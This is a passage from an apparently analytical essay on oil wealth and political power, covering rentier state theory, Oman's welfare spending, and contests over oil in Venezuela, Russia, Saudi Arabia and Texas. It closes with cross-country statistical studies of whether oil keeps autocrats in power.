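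The state breaks even on the school at a tax rate of 25 per cent and loses money below that. At 20 per cent it collects 8 and loses 2, and a state that has abolished taxes on its citizens loses the whole 10. Oil can put a state in this position because it allows the government to stop taxing. But the government could start taxing again, and untaxed families who could afford schooling would have good reason to pay for it themselves, because the child would keep the full 40.

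Education may also add less to output in an oil state. An oil boom can damage manufacturing and agriculture, which economists call the Dutch disease, and an educated worker then has fewer places to use her skills. If schooling that costs the state 10 raises her output by 30 instead of 40, the state collects 9 in tax and loses 1. AI that could do her job would push the gain in output towards zero. Even a government that received nothing from AI would then lose money on her schooling, so the incentive to educate her would disappear because her work had lost value, not because the government had new income.

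A rich ruler may also care less about extra money. A gain of 2 is 2 per cent of a revenue of 100, but less than 0.2 per cent of a revenue of 1,100. He would still prefer to have the gain, so this matters only if the school also causes him a problem that isn't financial, such as a quarrel with the clergy who run the existing schools.

Fear of an educated public makes a bigger difference. Suppose a ruler collects 100 in taxes and believes that the school would raise his chance of losing power by one percentage point. He builds it, because he is risking 1 per cent of 100, or 1, to gain 2. Another 1,000 from oil would make his position more valuable. He would then be risking 1 per cent of 1,100, or 11, for the same gain, so he would not build the school.

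But if he believes that schools make people contented and lower his risk by one point, oil gives him a stronger reason to build them. The theory therefore can't be used to predict what he will do without an assumption about what he fears.

### Welfare or neglect

Scholars have long disagreed about whether rulers of oil states will provide for their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) describes two predictions. Followers of rentier state theory expect rulers to buy loyalty with health care, schools and subsidies. Researchers who build mathematical models of oil states expect them to neglect the population, because rulers gain little from growth outside the oil industry and because healthy, educated people are better able to organise against them.

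Most statistical studies have supported the pessimists, but Eibl and Hertog point out a flaw in many of them. These studies compare countries with the same income per head, but oil itself raises income. A desert country with oil may have the average income of an industrial country but much worse schools. Without the oil it would probably have been poor, so it should be compared with poor countries, and its schools might look good next to theirs. A few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education.

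A ruler can also buy loyalty without providing for everyone. Jensen and Wantchekon (2004), in *Resource Wealth and Political Regimes in Africa*, describe governments that used resource income to give jobs and favours to chosen supporters. In mineral-rich Guinea, some 50,000 civil servants consumed more than half of the budget. Jensen and Wantchekon argue that the danger to democracy comes from the government's discretion over who receives the money. An opposition that cannot match these favours may turn to riots or a coup, and the government may ban the opposition before that happens.

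Eibl and Hertog expect most rulers with oil income to keep it for themselves and a small circle of allies. They think this changes when an organised movement with popular support threatens to take over the central government. The ruler then has a reason to spend part of his income on winning over the public, to avoid losing all of it. A brief riot does not have this effect, and neither does a quarrel within the elite, which he can settle by paying the people involved. Separatists are also hard to win over with public services such as clinics, because they want their own country.

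Oil matters in this argument because it pays for both clinics and soldiers. A poor government facing a revolt may have to choose between them, and it will often choose soldiers.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog begin by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than 8,000 dollars per head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years and remained above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

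Child mortality normally means deaths before age five, and infant mortality means deaths before age one, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. If the labels are right, the real gap is wider than the figures show, because child mortality includes infant deaths.

The timing of the oil income is a more serious problem. Equatorial Guinea had little oil income to spend on clinics for much of the period since 1971, and Jensen and Wantchekon still called it Africa's newest major oil producer in 2004. Its high mortality in 2010, after years of large revenues, is better evidence of neglect than its slow progress over four decades.

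Oman's own history is more informative, because the country had oil revenue before it had schools. Sultan Said, who ruled when the revenue began in the 1960s, refused to share it. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country, and in 1969 another movement began organising in the north. After the northern movement attacked the armed forces in 1970, Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British support. Total government spending more than doubled by 1971. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also spent more on the army, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

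Eibl and Hertog draw on British diplomatic records, which show that Qaboos and his advisers saw development as a way to prevent revolution. But Said had faced the same rebellion for five years and built almost nothing. The threat led to welfare only after Qaboos, with British help, replaced Said as ruler. Oman's oil income was also growing quickly. Eibl and Hertog accept that Britain's role makes the case unusual, so they tested their argument on other countries.

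They used a database in which experts rate how seriously organised movements threaten each country's regime. They compared each threatened country with a weighted combination of unthreatened countries whose health or schooling had previously followed a similar path. In the oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment averaged about 15 percentage points above the comparison over the fifteen years after the threat appeared. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal. Oil-poor countries that faced similar movements saw no such gains, and results were mixed in oil-rich countries that faced separatists.

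The estimate for secondary schools is based on only nine threatened oil-rich countries. The method accounts for earlier trends, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the threat from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as the arrival of a ruler with different aims, as happened in Oman.

Still, the finding is a problem for the idea that rulers with oil money can ignore their citizens. People who pay no tax may still obtain schools and clinics if they can endanger the government, but they don't necessarily gain control over it. Eibl and Hertog also find that physical repression increased after these threats, in countries with and without oil. Qaboos remained sultan until his death in 2020 without facing an election.

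## Domestic contests for oil money in Venezuela, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Texas

The foreign companies that lost their oilfields in the 1970s could appeal to their home governments and sell oil from other countries. A domestic oil company often can do neither, and the government can arrest its owners and managers. But they can finance political parties, win over voters and make friends in the ministries. The leading AI developers in the United States and China are also domestic companies, so contests within one country are a closer parallel to their position than the OPEC takeovers.

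Domestic contests for oil money ended very differently in Venezuela, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Texas. The outcomes depended partly on who knew how to run the industry, who legally owned it and who commanded the soldiers and police.

### Four types of ownership

Writers on the resource curse have usually assumed that the state owns the oil. Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012), in *Taking Domestic Politics Seriously*, reject that assumption, using records of ownership in oil-rich developing countries from the late 1800s to 2005. In *State Ownership with Control versus Private Domestic Ownership* (2012), they distinguish four types of ownership. Under state ownership with control, the state owns and runs the industry. Under state ownership without control, the state owns the industry but foreign companies do much of the work of running it. Khanna (2016) gives Angola and Qatar as examples. The third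 type is private foreign ownership, which includes the old concessions. Under the fourth, private domestic ownership, the country's own citizens own the oil companies.

Only a handful of developing countries adopted private domestic ownership in the twentieth century. State ownership with control had overtaken private foreign ownership by 1970 and remained the most common type for more than thirty years. This shift predates the largest OPEC takeovers, probably because a count of countries gives a small producer as much weight as Saudi Arabia.

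Jones Luong and Weinthal argue that private domestic owners can constrain officials. When the state both owns and runs the industry, the officials who collect the money and the managers who pay it belong to the same circle, so they can settle each payment privately and gain little from a written rule. A private owner and a tax official are separate parties who can hurt each other. The official can raise the tax or revoke a licence, and the owner can hide profits, stop investing or fund an opposition campaign. After enough damaging disputes, both may prefer a fixed rule.

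Suppose an oil company earns 100 and the tax rate is 50 per cent. The company hides 60 of its profit, pays 20 in tax on the rest and spends 10 on accountants and bribes. The owner keeps 70 and worries about an investigation. If the government lowers the rate to 30 per cent and the company declares everything, the government receives 30 instead of 20, and the owner still keeps 70 but no longer has to worry about an investigation. Officials who took the bribes lose their income from them, which is one reason such bargains are hard to reach. The bargain lasts only while the government cannot get more by seizing the company.

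*The Myth of the Resource Curse* (Jones Luong and Weinthal, 2012) draws its evidence from the oil-rich states of the former Soviet Union. These states inherited the same institutions in 1991 but chose different types of ownership for their oil, and their tax systems had diverged by the mid-2000s. Their common inheritance makes this comparison more convincing than one between, say, Norway and Nigeria. But it covers only five states, and their rulers chose the type of ownership. A ruler who expected to need the public's taxes anyway may have been more willing to let private owners have the oil.

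### The managers of PDVSA

Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976 and placed it under a new state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA). The foreign companies left, but their Venezuelan managers and engineers stayed and kept running the fields. The state still needed them, just as the buyer of Hart's coal mine still needed the people who ran the mine.

These managers distrusted politicians, with some reason. In 1982 the government, short of foreign currency, took over the company's dollar reserves. PDVSA then began buying shares in refineries in Germany and the United States, where its money would be harder for the government to reach. In his 2002 essay *Subversive Oil*, Bernard Mommer called this a subversive movement inside the national oil industry. The blogger ow (2006), who republished the essay, writes that the managers wanted to ignore OPEC, pump as much as possible, pay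 the government as little as possible and build a large and independent company. Mommer was a partisan in this quarrel and later became a deputy oil minister. The managers could reply that money left in the company would produce more oil.

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer, won the presidency in late 1998. He wanted PDVSA to respect OPEC's limits and pay more to the state. In early 2002 he appointed a new board, and in April he dismissed seven executives on live television. Days later, after huge protests, military officers removed him from office. Loyal troops brought him back within two days, and he reinstated the executives. But the dispute over control of the company continued, and Fortune (2026) traces the strike that followed to anger over the dismissals.

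The strike began on 2 December 2002, as part of a general strike to force Chávez from power. Former PDVSA officials quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* said that production fell from 3.2 million barrels a day to 340,000, and that private licensees pumped half of what remained. PDVSA normally supplied more than half of the government's revenue.

MEED's *Venezuela's 'Oil commander' is the joker in OPEC's pack* reported that Chávez had failed to break the strike by using the military or sacking strikers, and that critics considered the Brazilian oil workers he brought in a failure. He then relied on retired employees and staff who had refused to join the strike. By February 2003 he had dismissed as many as 12,000 of the company's 38,000 workers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high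 hurdles*. In March the Los Angeles Times (2003) put the number at about 16,000. By then even the strikers and independent analysts estimated production at about 2 million barrels a day, more than 60 per cent of the pre-strike level.

The strikers had overestimated how badly the government needed them in the short run. They had also stopped an industry they did not own. A private owner who closes a well can sell the oil later, while PDVSA's managers went without pay. Chávez kept the army's loyalty and the legal right to appoint the company's board, and he was willing to lose revenue for two months.

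He then made sure the dismissed staff could not bargain again. A 2008 Human Rights Watch report found that the government had blacklisted them and that private oil firms had been told not to hire them. Venezuelan law did not permit strikes against the government's economic and social policies, although the International Labour Organization holds that workers should have that right. Many of the engineers left for Colombia, Canada and other oil-producing countries.

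Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA's credibility push bumps up against lingering concerns over more political unrest* (2003) reported that, a year after the strike began, PDVSA insisted it had almost fully recovered. But Hernández and Monaldi (2016), in *Weathering Collapse*, found that production had declined for most of the previous eighteen years, even though the real oil price rose by 120 per cent between 2000 and 2014. They think the dismissals left PDVSA with limited ability to operate, but they also give many other causes for the decline. The government made the company pay for social programmes and sell fuel at home below cost. It also nationalised most of the private projects and committed part of the exports to repaying its debts to China.

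Production fell much faster in the fields that PDVSA ran alone than in its joint ventures. This fits the view that the company had lost its expertise, though the joint ventures also had many of the newer fields. Starting in 2019, American sanctions reduced exports further.

Chávez escaped most of the consequences. Voters re-elected him in 2006 and 2012, and he died in 2013 while oil was selling for about 100 dollars a barrel. In January 2026 American forces captured his successor, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune reports that President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time and would claim part of its oil exports. World Oil's *Venezuela issues sweeping oil regulations to expand private sector role* (2026) reports that new regulations in July opened every stage of the industry, from production to petrol stations, to private companies. They are the country's first full oil regulations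 since 1943, according to Silva (2026) in *Venezuela's New Oil Rulebook Runs 29 Pages and Never Says PDVSA*. By November PDVSA had signed 84 oil and gas deals, but according to Silva Santos (2026), in *Venezuela Says It Has Signed 84 Oil Deals*, production was still near 1.2 million barrels a day, little more than a third of the level before the strike.

### Yukos and Russia's private owners

Private owners took over Russia's oil in the 1990s. In late 1995 the government needed cash and borrowed it from Russian banks, with shares in state companies as security. It never repaid the loans, and the banks sold the shares at auctions they organised, usually to their own affiliates. Menatep, the bank of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, obtained 78 per cent of the oil company Yukos for a little over 300 million dollars. Within a few years Yukos was worth many times as much. Most Russians regarded the auctions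 as theft, so few people would defend the new owners' legal title.

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and, by most accounts, told the leading businessmen that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. But Treisman (2010) records in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* that Khodorkovsky funded the political opposition and civil society groups. Khodorkovsky also lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes and discussed selling a large part of Yukos to an American oil company, a sale that would have made the company riskier to seize.

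Police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky himself in October. The tax authorities then reopened Yukos's accounts and demanded back taxes that eventually exceeded 20 billion dollars, while the courts froze assets that the company could have sold to pay them. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that pumped about 60 per cent of Yukos's oil. An unknown company registered in the provincial city of Tver won with a bid of 9.35 billion dollars. Within days the state oil company Rosneft bought that company and so acquired the oilfields, which turned Rosneft from a minor producer into one of the largest in Russia.

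The government did all this without a nationalisation law. Like other Russian oil companies, Yukos had avoided tax by selling its oil through shell companies in low-tax regions, so the tax claims had some basis. But in 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main purpose had been to bankrupt the company and take its assets, and awarded the former majority shareholders about 50 billion dollars. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the award in 2025, and Russia has refused to pay.

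Expertise did not protect Khodorkovsky, because Rosneft acquired Yuganskneftegaz as a working business and its engineers kept pumping oil for the new owner. The other oil magnates did not unite behind him either. In 2005 Roman Abramovich and his partners sold their oil company, Sibneft, to the state gas company Gazprom for about 13 billion dollars. They lost control but kept their freedom and a great deal of money.

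Treisman nevertheless thought in 2010 that private ownership still restrained the Russian state. State-controlled companies produced only 37 to 42 per cent of the country's oil in 2008. Oil and gas supplied about a third of the budget in 2007, compared with more than 70 per cent in Kuwait or Oman. The government had to collect much of this oil and gas revenue from private companies, and it had built a modern system of income, payroll and value added taxes for the rest of its revenue, roughly as Jones Luong and Weinthal would predict.

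But Treisman also noted that the owners of private oil companies relied on friends in high office to protect them. He thought they might change sides if the government weakened. He argued that a contest with one weak side still differs from "a game with just one side". The state's share has grown since he wrote. Rosneft bought the large private producer TNK-BP in 2013. In 2014 the state took back another, Bashneft, after putting its main owner under house arrest, and Rosneft bought it two years later. In a thesis on coercive takeovers in Putin's Russia, Yorke groups Bashneft with Yukos and Russneft.

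Jones Luong and Weinthal may be right that private owners encourage a government to build a better tax system, but the Russian government used that system to remove one such owner, Khodorkovsky. Rising oil prices also made Yukos more attractive to seize, which fits the pattern Guriev and colleagues found in earlier nationalisations. Khodorkovsky's politics and his oil both gave the government a motive, and the record does not show which mattered more.

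### The Saudi ruling family and private business

By 1980 Saudi Arabia had bought Aramco from its American owners, so the remaining contest was over who inside the kingdom would benefit from the oil. The ruling family, the Al Saud, had the strongest position. In *All in the Family* (1999), the political scientist Michael Herb attributed its strength to dynastic monarchy, in which the ruler's relatives hold the most important government posts. A prince passed over for the throne may receive the defence or interior ministry instead, which gives him a reason to accept the decision. And because princes command the armed forces and the police, an outsider has little chance of staging a coup.

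Herb traces the system to Kuwait in 1938, when the ruling family drove merchants out of the administration and gave their posts to relatives. Other Gulf monarchies later did the same. He doubts that oil alone kept them in power, since the kings of Iraq and Libya and the shah of Iran also had oil but were overthrown. None of those three had distributed government posts among their relatives in this way.

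Saudi merchants once had some influence because the king borrowed from them and lived partly on customs duties. Oil reversed that dependence, and the merchants came to rely on government contracts. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, write that the old merchant families of the Gulf want firmer legal protection from the growing number of royals, who expect special benefits in business.

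The managers of the state companies fared better. In 2010 Steffen Hertog, another political scientist, asked why Aramco and the chemicals company SABIC were profitable and well run when so many state companies in other oil countries were not. He found that Saudi rulers had shielded them from the rest of the bureaucracy and let them hire and invest on commercial grounds. Part of his explanation is that the Al Saud had not promised state jobs to their followers, and nobody could force them to fill Aramco with supporters. In countries where populist movements had taken power, rulers had made such promises and used the state companies to keep them.

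Aramco and PDVSA both inherited skilled staff from foreign companies. PDVSA's managers used their independence to resist elected governments. The Saudi royal family granted Aramco's managers their independence and could reduce it, and the managers had no prospect of removing the family. In 2019, for example, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made the head of the kingdom's public wealth fund the chairman of Aramco.

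In November 2017, a few months after Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince, the Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. They included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the kingdom's best-known investor, and Bakr bin Laden, the chairman of its largest construction company. The government called this a campaign against corruption. In January 2018 the attorney general said that the authorities had summoned 381 people and that settlements would bring the state more than 400 billion riyals (about $106 billion) in property, shares and cash. The government published neither the charges nor the settlement terms, so outsiders could not check that figure.

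Alwaleed had the kind of movable wealth that Bates and Lien thought would give its owner influence. Saudi courts could not seize his large investments abroad, but he was in Riyadh, and by detaining him the government could demand that he hand them over.

The detentions also weakened the arrangement that Herb had described. On the day they began, the king removed Prince Miteb, a son of the previous king, from command of the National Guard, the one large armed force outside the crown prince's control. Miteb was soon detained too. One branch of the family had now prevailed over the others, decades after the family as a whole had prevailed over the merchants.

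### Private oil and public regulation in Texas

In most countries the state owns the oil underground, but in Texas it generally belongs to the landowner, who can lease the rights to an oil company in return for a royalty, traditionally one eighth of production. Oil therefore enriched thousands of farmers and ranchers as well as the companies. The state also owns oil land, which helps pay for schools and universities, but most of the oil has always been private.

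Texas courts also applied the "rule of capture", under which oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it has flowed from under a neighbour's land. An owner who waited might lose the oil, so owners drilled as fast as they could. The East Texas field was discovered in 1930, and within a year it was producing nearly a million barrels a day. The price fell from about a dollar a barrel to as little as 10 cents.

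The Texas Railroad Commission, an elected body that regulated oil as well as railroads, tried to limit production. The large companies mostly supported it, but many small producers needed immediate income and ignored its orders or fought them in court. In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling, a founder of Humble Oil, declared martial law in the field and sent National Guard troops to close the wells. Their commander was a lawyer for another large oil company. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1932 that the governor had exceeded his powers.

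The producers' victory in court did not last, because the legislature passed a law that let the commission set production according to demand. In 1935 Congress banned the interstate shipment of oil pumped above the quotas. For almost forty years the commission decided how much each well in Texas could produce, so the owners kept their property but lost part of their residual control over it.

Most producers gained from the limits on production. A field that sells a million barrels a day at 10 cents earns 100,000 dollars a day. If the regulator cuts production to 400,000 barrels and the price recovers to a dollar, the field earns 400,000 dollars and has oil left for later. The producers could not have done this themselves, because each would have been tempted to cheat and an agreement could have broken the antitrust laws. OPEC's founders studied the Texas system. The commission lost its influence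 over the world price in the early 1970s, when American wells had no spare capacity left.

The industry also gained influence in Washington. From 1926, federal law let oil producers deduct 27.5 per cent of the gross income from an oil property from their taxable income, up to half of the property's profit. On a barrel sold for 3 dollars, 82.5 cents could be untaxed, and the deduction continued even after the owner had recovered the cost of the well. Sam Rayburn, a Texan who was Speaker of the House of Representatives for most of the period from 1940 to 1961, kept opponents of the deduction off the committee that wrote the tax laws. Congress first reduced the deduction in 1969 and withdrew it from the largest companies in 1975.

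Texas has taxed oil production at 4.6 per cent of the oil's value since 1951, but it relies mainly on sales and property taxes, and its government never became independent of taxpayers. In *Rethinking the resource curse* (2006), Jones Luong and Weinthal proposed that concentrated wealth impoverishes a state while dispersed wealth enriches it. Texas fits that description better than Russia does. But Texas oil owners had enough influence to keep their own taxes low for decades, so they constrained officials partly for their own benefit.

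### Pressure on business at middling oil wealth

Cammett and colleagues found that among autocracies, the rule of law, as perceived by businesspeople and other observers between 2010 and 2014, was weakest at middling levels of oil wealth. This is surprising because governments with the most oil money need private business least, and so might be expected to treat it worst. In 2014 oil and gas rents per head were 35,492 dollars in Qatar and 27,854 in Kuwait, compared with 3,581 in Iraq and 1,595 in Algeria. Qatar and Kuwait scored much better on the rule of law than Iraq and Algeria, but so did Jordan and Morocco, which have almost no oil.

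In their explanation, a ruler can prevent a rebellion by paying the public as much as it could expect to gain from rebelling. That amount is the oil income multiplied by the chance of success, minus the private income that the fighting would destroy. A larger private sector raises the amount by giving the public more money to rebel with, but also lowers it by giving the public more to lose.

Suppose a rebellion would destroy a fifth of private income. The ruler can weaken property rights and have a private sector with an income of 20, or strengthen them and have one with an income of 100.

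| Oil income | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Payment needed with a small private sector | Payment needed with a large private sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% if the sector is small, 70% if large | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20% if the sector is small, 70% if large | 6 | 15 |
| 500 | 95% in both cases | 471 | 455 |

With an oil income of 5, the public would lose more by fighting than it could win, so the ruler can let business grow and tax it. With an income of 50, a large private sector would raise the payment from 6 to 15, so he is better off holding business back. With an income of 500, so much oil money has reached the public that people could win a rebellion whatever he does about business. He then wants them to have as much to lose as possible, and a large private sector lowers the payment from 471 to 455.

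The last of these steps is the least plausible, because it implies that the citizens of Qatar could overthrow their ruler almost at will and that he therefore hands over nearly all the oil income. Cammett and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to produce the pattern they had in mind. The pattern in the data could also have another cause. The richest Gulf states are small monarchies, while the governments of Algeria, Iraq and Syria favoured state control of the economy from the 1960s onwards. The measure of the rule of law also covers how states treat businesses more than how they treat citizens, and in Qatar the royal family does not face the same scrutiny as foreign residents.

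*Oil, Natural Gas, and Intrastate Conflict* (Wegenast 2015) gives some indirect evidence that rebellion matters. Earlier studies had found that the risk of civil conflict rises and then falls as oil and gas production increases. In Wegenast's data on 40 countries from 1989 to 2010, this pattern appeared only where state-owned companies extracted the oil. Rebels may see more to gain from capturing a government that controls the oil, but governments that already fear rebellion may also be more likely to nationalize it.

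Russia fits the argument about middling wealth. Treisman puts its oil and gas production in 2006 at about 2,800 dollars per head at world prices, and its government attacked an owner who was financing the opposition. Saudi Arabia is harder to fit. Its rents were 12,416 dollars per head in 2014, and the fall in the oil price after that year moved it towards the middle before the 2017 detentions at the Ritz-Carlton. But low oil income in the 1990s had led the kingdom to adopt reforms favouring private business, so lost revenue alone cannot explain the detentions. Texas falls outside the theory because Cammett and colleagues found the pattern only in non-democracies.

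### Which conditions favoured officials, managers or owners

Officials won where they had loyal armed forces, faced no court that could stop them and could keep enough oil flowing during the contest. Chávez barely met the last condition. If production had stayed near 340,000 barrels a day for a year, he might have had to bring the managers back. Putin met it easily because Yukos's employees kept working.

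Being hard to replace was not enough to secure managers' independence. PDVSA's managers could halt production, but they had no claim on the oil and no income while it stayed in the ground. Aramco's managers kept much of their independence because the rulers found it profitable, but the managers never tested whether they could keep it if the rulers changed their minds.

Private owners did best in Texas, where the courts could overrule a governor and thousands of royalty owners had votes. In Russia, the public despised Khodorkovsky's ownership of Yukos, and the courts followed the government's lead. The Texas owners financed campaigns and much of the state's economy depended on them, but Yukos's owners also had something to offer officials.

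Four cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Texas differs from Russia in its courts, the number of its oil owners, the age of their property rights and its place in a larger federation, and any of these could explain why its owners kept their oil. Dramatic conflicts also attract more attention than quiet ones. Yukos was broken up, but Lukoil and Surgutneftegas, two large Russian oil companies whose managers avoided challenging Putin, remained in private hands. Venezuela is the only one of the four where the industry's skilled staff tried to defeat a government by stopping work, so it provides the only evidence here of how long a government could hold out.

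## Does oil income keep autocrats in power? The cross-country tests

The histories of Venezuela, Russia and Saudi Arabia show how rulers won control of oil money, but not whether they would have lasted as long without it. To find out, political scientists have compared large numbers of countries with and without oil. The claim they test, often summed up as "oil hinders democracy", can mean that oil helps an existing dictatorship survive or that it turns a democracy into a dictatorship. Either effect might occur because the state collects the rents, as rentier state theory holds, or because of something else that oil does to a country.

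### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

The Middle East was a poor place to test the theory, because nearly all its governments had been authoritarian since independence, whether or not they had oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, therefore compared 113 countries worldwide between 1971 and 1997. He scored them using Polity, an index of how countries choose and limit their rulers, rescaled to run from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). He tested whether a country's exports of oil, gas and coal, as a share of its gross domestic product (GDP), helped to predict its score five years later. He allowed for the country's earlier score, its income per head, the Muslim share of its population and its membership of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

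A rise in fuel exports equal to 14 per cent of GDP lowered a country's score by 0.49 points over five years. A country whose fuel exports came to about 45 per cent of GDP, as those of Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola did in the 1990s, would lose 1.5 points. Exports of copper and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Rentier state theory predicts this difference, since farming usually yields little rent and the money goes to private growers.

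Oil also makes a country richer, and in Ross's data higher income favoured democracy, which offset part of the damage. He calculated the net effect of a discovery worth 10 billion dollars a year in a country of 20 million people. The country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its income started at 800 dollars per head, but by only 0.16 if it started at 8,000 dollars.

Ross considered three explanations. First, low taxes and government handouts might lead people to demand less of their government. Second, governments might spend oil money on soldiers and police. Third, oil might make a country rich without moving its people into the schools, factories and offices where many scholars think demands for democracy develop. To test each explanation, he added a measure of it to his calculation. If oil weakens democracy by keeping taxes low, for example, the estimated effect of oil should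 shrink once taxes are included.

Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic. Including these taxes reduced the effect of oil on democracy by 17 per cent, the largest reduction in these tests. But the link with taxes disappeared when Ross measured them two or three years before democracy instead of one, so people seemed to react to a tax rise quickly or not at all. Including government spending reduced the effect of oil by 7 per cent. Oil exporters also had larger military budgets, which accounted for 6 per cent of the effect, though they did not have more soldiers.

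The evidence on social change was weaker. Countries with more workers in industry were more democratic, but Ross found no clear link between democracy and school enrolment or the growth of cities. In the smaller group of countries that reported employment figures, oil had no clear effect on democracy, so employment could not be tested as an explanation for it. He called all these tests suggestive, and even taxation left most of the effect of oil unexplained.

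### Comparing countries with themselves

Countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Suppose one country has always had a powerful royal family and scores 2 for democracy, while another has had a parliament for a century and scores 8. The monarchy discovers oil, and its score stays at 2. A researcher who compares the two countries might conclude that oil lowers a country's score by 6 points, although nothing changed when the oil arrived. The gap comes from the monarchy's history, which the researcher left out. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

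Ross could allow for income and religion because he had figures for them, but no such figure exists for a country's whole history. One remedy is to give each country its own baseline and study only its changes from that baseline. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

His measure of oil had another weakness. If a country exports 10 billion dollars of oil and the rest of its economy produces 90 billion, oil makes up 10 per cent of GDP. If bad government shrinks the rest of the economy to 10 billion, oil makes up 50 per cent, although oil exports have not grown. Misrule can therefore make a country look more dependent on oil, which a researcher may mistake for evidence that oil causes misrule.

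Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve these problems with data from as far back as 1800, which let them follow countries from before they had oil. They compared each country with itself over time and found no resource curse. In their main calculation, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also examined, one at a time, 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. According to Andersen and Ross, who later reanalysed the data, only 8 fitted the resource curse, with democracy falling as resource income rose. In 19 countries democracy rose with resource income, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

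### The break around 1980

Andersen and Ross thought most of those two centuries contained little information about oil. No country produced any before 1860. In 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. By 2006, 49 did.

They also objected that comparing a country only with its own past is not enough. Democracy spread through much of the world from the mid-1970s onwards. If an oil state's democracy score rose from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale during those years while similar countries without oil rose from 30 to 60, the oil state became more democratic, but oil may still have held it back. Haber and Menaldo did compare oil states with their neighbours in one set of tests. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil in those tests to change after 1980, it became more negative in all four versions, and the change was statistically significant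 in three.

The simplest evidence for a break is the percentage of autocracies that became democracies in an average year.

| Dividing line between oil and non-oil countries | Period | Non-oil countries | Oil countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars of oil income per head | 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 100 dollars of oil income per head | 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 |
| 500 dollars of oil income per head | 1940–1980 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
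| 500 dollars of oil income per head | 1981–2002 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

If a dictatorship had a steady 3.70 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year, its chance of doing so within 22 years would be 56 per cent. At 1.56 per cent a year, the chance would be 29 per cent, and at 0.74 per cent it would be 15 per cent.

With the lower threshold for counting a country as an oil producer, oil dictatorships fell at about the same rate after 1980 as before, while the rate for other dictatorships more than doubled. Oil dictatorships therefore became more secure mainly in comparison with the others. The rate for oil dictatorships dropped sharply only among the larger producers.

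The table does not adjust for other differences between countries, so Andersen and Ross repeated Haber and Menaldo's calculations, giving each country its own baseline, and allowed the effect of oil to change partway through the period. The effect turned negative in the early 1980s, but its size depended heavily on the year they chose for the change. An extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per head lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if they set the change at 1980, and by 4.7 points if they set it at 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores. Andersen and Ross believe these figures understate the effect on dictatorships, because the calculations include democracies, where other studies had found no average effect.

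They attribute the break to the takeovers of the 1970s, which gave dictators most of the oil rents just before the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s. But they write that they "cannot prove" this without more reliable data on nationalisation. Because the transfer of rents often took five or ten years, they used one break for all countries instead of dating each country's takeover. The rise in oil prices in the same decade would also have enriched dictators, even if the companies had kept half the profits.

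### Missing figures and dictatorships that never change

Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies. Most researchers drop any observation with a missing figure, which leaves too many democracies in their samples. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, found that leading studies had dropped an average of more than 40 per cent of their eligible observations. In Haber and Menaldo's data, the share was two thirds.

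Lall filled each gap with several plausible values estimated from the available figures. He then ran each study's calculations on every completed dataset and combined the results. The findings, which had conflicted, now mostly showed a curse, but only in the period after the nationalisations. His method works only if the published figures are a good guide to the missing ones, which is hard to check when a government hides its failures.

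In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016) found no reliable long-run effect of oil on Polity scores, political rights or civil liberties. They studied 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008, leaving out countries, such as Norway and the United States, that were already full democracies when they developed their oil industries. They let the effect of oil vary between countries and separated its lasting effects from yearly swings. They concluded that Andersen and Ross's result for the years after 1980 was not robust.

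The Polity test, however, could not include nine countries whose scores never changed, among them Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Libya and the United Arab Emirates. The method explains changes in democracy, so it cannot use a dictatorship that stays the same for 35 years, even though rentier state theory predicts such stability. The results for political rights and civil liberties are harder to dismiss, because those tests included these countries.

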